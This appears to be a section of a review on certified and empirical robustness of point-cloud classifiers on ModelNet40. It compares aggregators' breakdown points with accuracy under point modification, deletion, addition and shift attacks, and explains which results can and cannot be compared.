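### Breakdown points and measured accuracy

A breakdown point is also proven, but it describes the aggregator rather than the classifier's predictions. Gould and colleagues' 2019 tests with random outliers show that it is a poor guide to accuracy. For networks trained without outliers, the last column gives the smallest tested share of outliers at which accuracy was at least 5 percentage points below its value on clean data.

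| Aggregator | Breakdown point, 2,048 points | Accuracy down by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.05% | 1% |
| Mean | 0.05% | 20% |
| Huber | 50% | 20% |
| Pseudo-Huber | 50% | 30% |
| Welsch | Depends on the data | 30% |
| Truncated quadratic | Depends on the data | 40% |

A classifier that aggregates with the mean starts to lose accuracy at 400 times the mean's breakdown point, whereas one that uses Huber's estimator starts to lose accuracy well below that estimator's breakdown point.

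A breakdown point is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of points needed to change a prediction. Below it, the pooled value can still cross a decision boundary. Above it, an attack can still fail, because the head may give the correct label even when the pooled value has moved far, or because no point in the permitted region may have the required feature values.

Measured accuracy is also a poor guide to the breakdown point. Under Sun and colleagues' shift attacks, median pooling, which has a breakdown point of one half, kept only 7.5% accuracy, while FSPool, whose breakdown point is normally 1/n, kept 29.8%. A proof connecting the two would have to track the possible pooled values through the classifier head, as the interval certificate for median pooling does.

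### The main results in one table

All results below are for ModelNet40. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash means the study gives clean accuracy only as a curve or not at all. The proven result for shifts is an estimate over all test objects, as in the training comparison above.

| Classifier | Attack | Size of change | Points | Clean | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCert | Any mixture | 0.5% of points | 10,000 | – | 79 | Proven |
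| PointGuard, 256-point subsamples | Any mixture | 0.5% of points | 10,000 | – | 0 | Proven |
| Randomised smoothing | Modification | 0.5% of points | 10,000 | – | 0 | Proven |
| PointGuard, 16-point subsamples | Modification | 1.5% of points | 2,048 | – | 69.7 | Proven |
| PointNet, undefended | Modification | 1.5% of points | 2,048 | – | 0 | Measured |
| PointGuard, 16-point subsamples | Deletion | 4.9% of points | 2,048 | – | 64.3 | Proven |
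| DUP-Net | Deletion | 4.9% of points | 2,048 | – | 67.7 | Measured |
| PointNet, undefended | Optimised addition | 4.9% of points | 2,048 | 90.0 | 11.6 | Measured |
| PointNet, truncated quadratic | Random replacement | 30% of points | 2,048 | 85.4 | 83.2 | Measured |
| PointNet, median | One moved point | 0.1% of points | 1,024 | 74.5 | 74 | Measured |
| PointNet, maximum, provable training | Shift | 0.01 per coordinate | 2,048 | 77.4 | 73 | Proven |
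| PointNet, median, adversarial training | Shift | 0.05 per coordinate | 1,024 | 84.6 | 7.5 | Measured |
| PointNet, DeepSym, adversarial training | Shift | 0.05 per coordinate | 1,024 | 82.7 | 33.6 | Measured |
| FreqCert with PointNet | Shift | 1.25 in total | 1,024 | – | 78.9 | Measured |

The three results for 10,000-point clouds are comparable because Zhang and colleagues matched the methods' clean accuracy, but PointGuard's 69.7% comes from a different experimental setup and can't be compared with them directly. The two median-pooling results come from different networks and different kinds of attack, so the drop from 74% to 7.5% can't be attributed to any one change.

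Results for a share of changed points can't be ranked against results for a shift distance. The truncated quadratic's 83.2% with 30% outliers also can't be ranked against PointCert's 79% with 0.5% of points changed, despite the much larger share. The outliers were random, while PointCert's figure holds for any positions an attacker could choose.

Among the shift results, the 73% and the 33.6% are for budgets that differ by a factor of five. FreqCert's total budget of 1.25 is smaller than the 2.8 that a limit of 0.05 per coordinate permits across 1,024 points, but it lets the attacker concentrate the movement on a few points. Only median pooling and DeepSym share a budget, training method and attack, so theirs is the only direct comparison of aggregators in the table.
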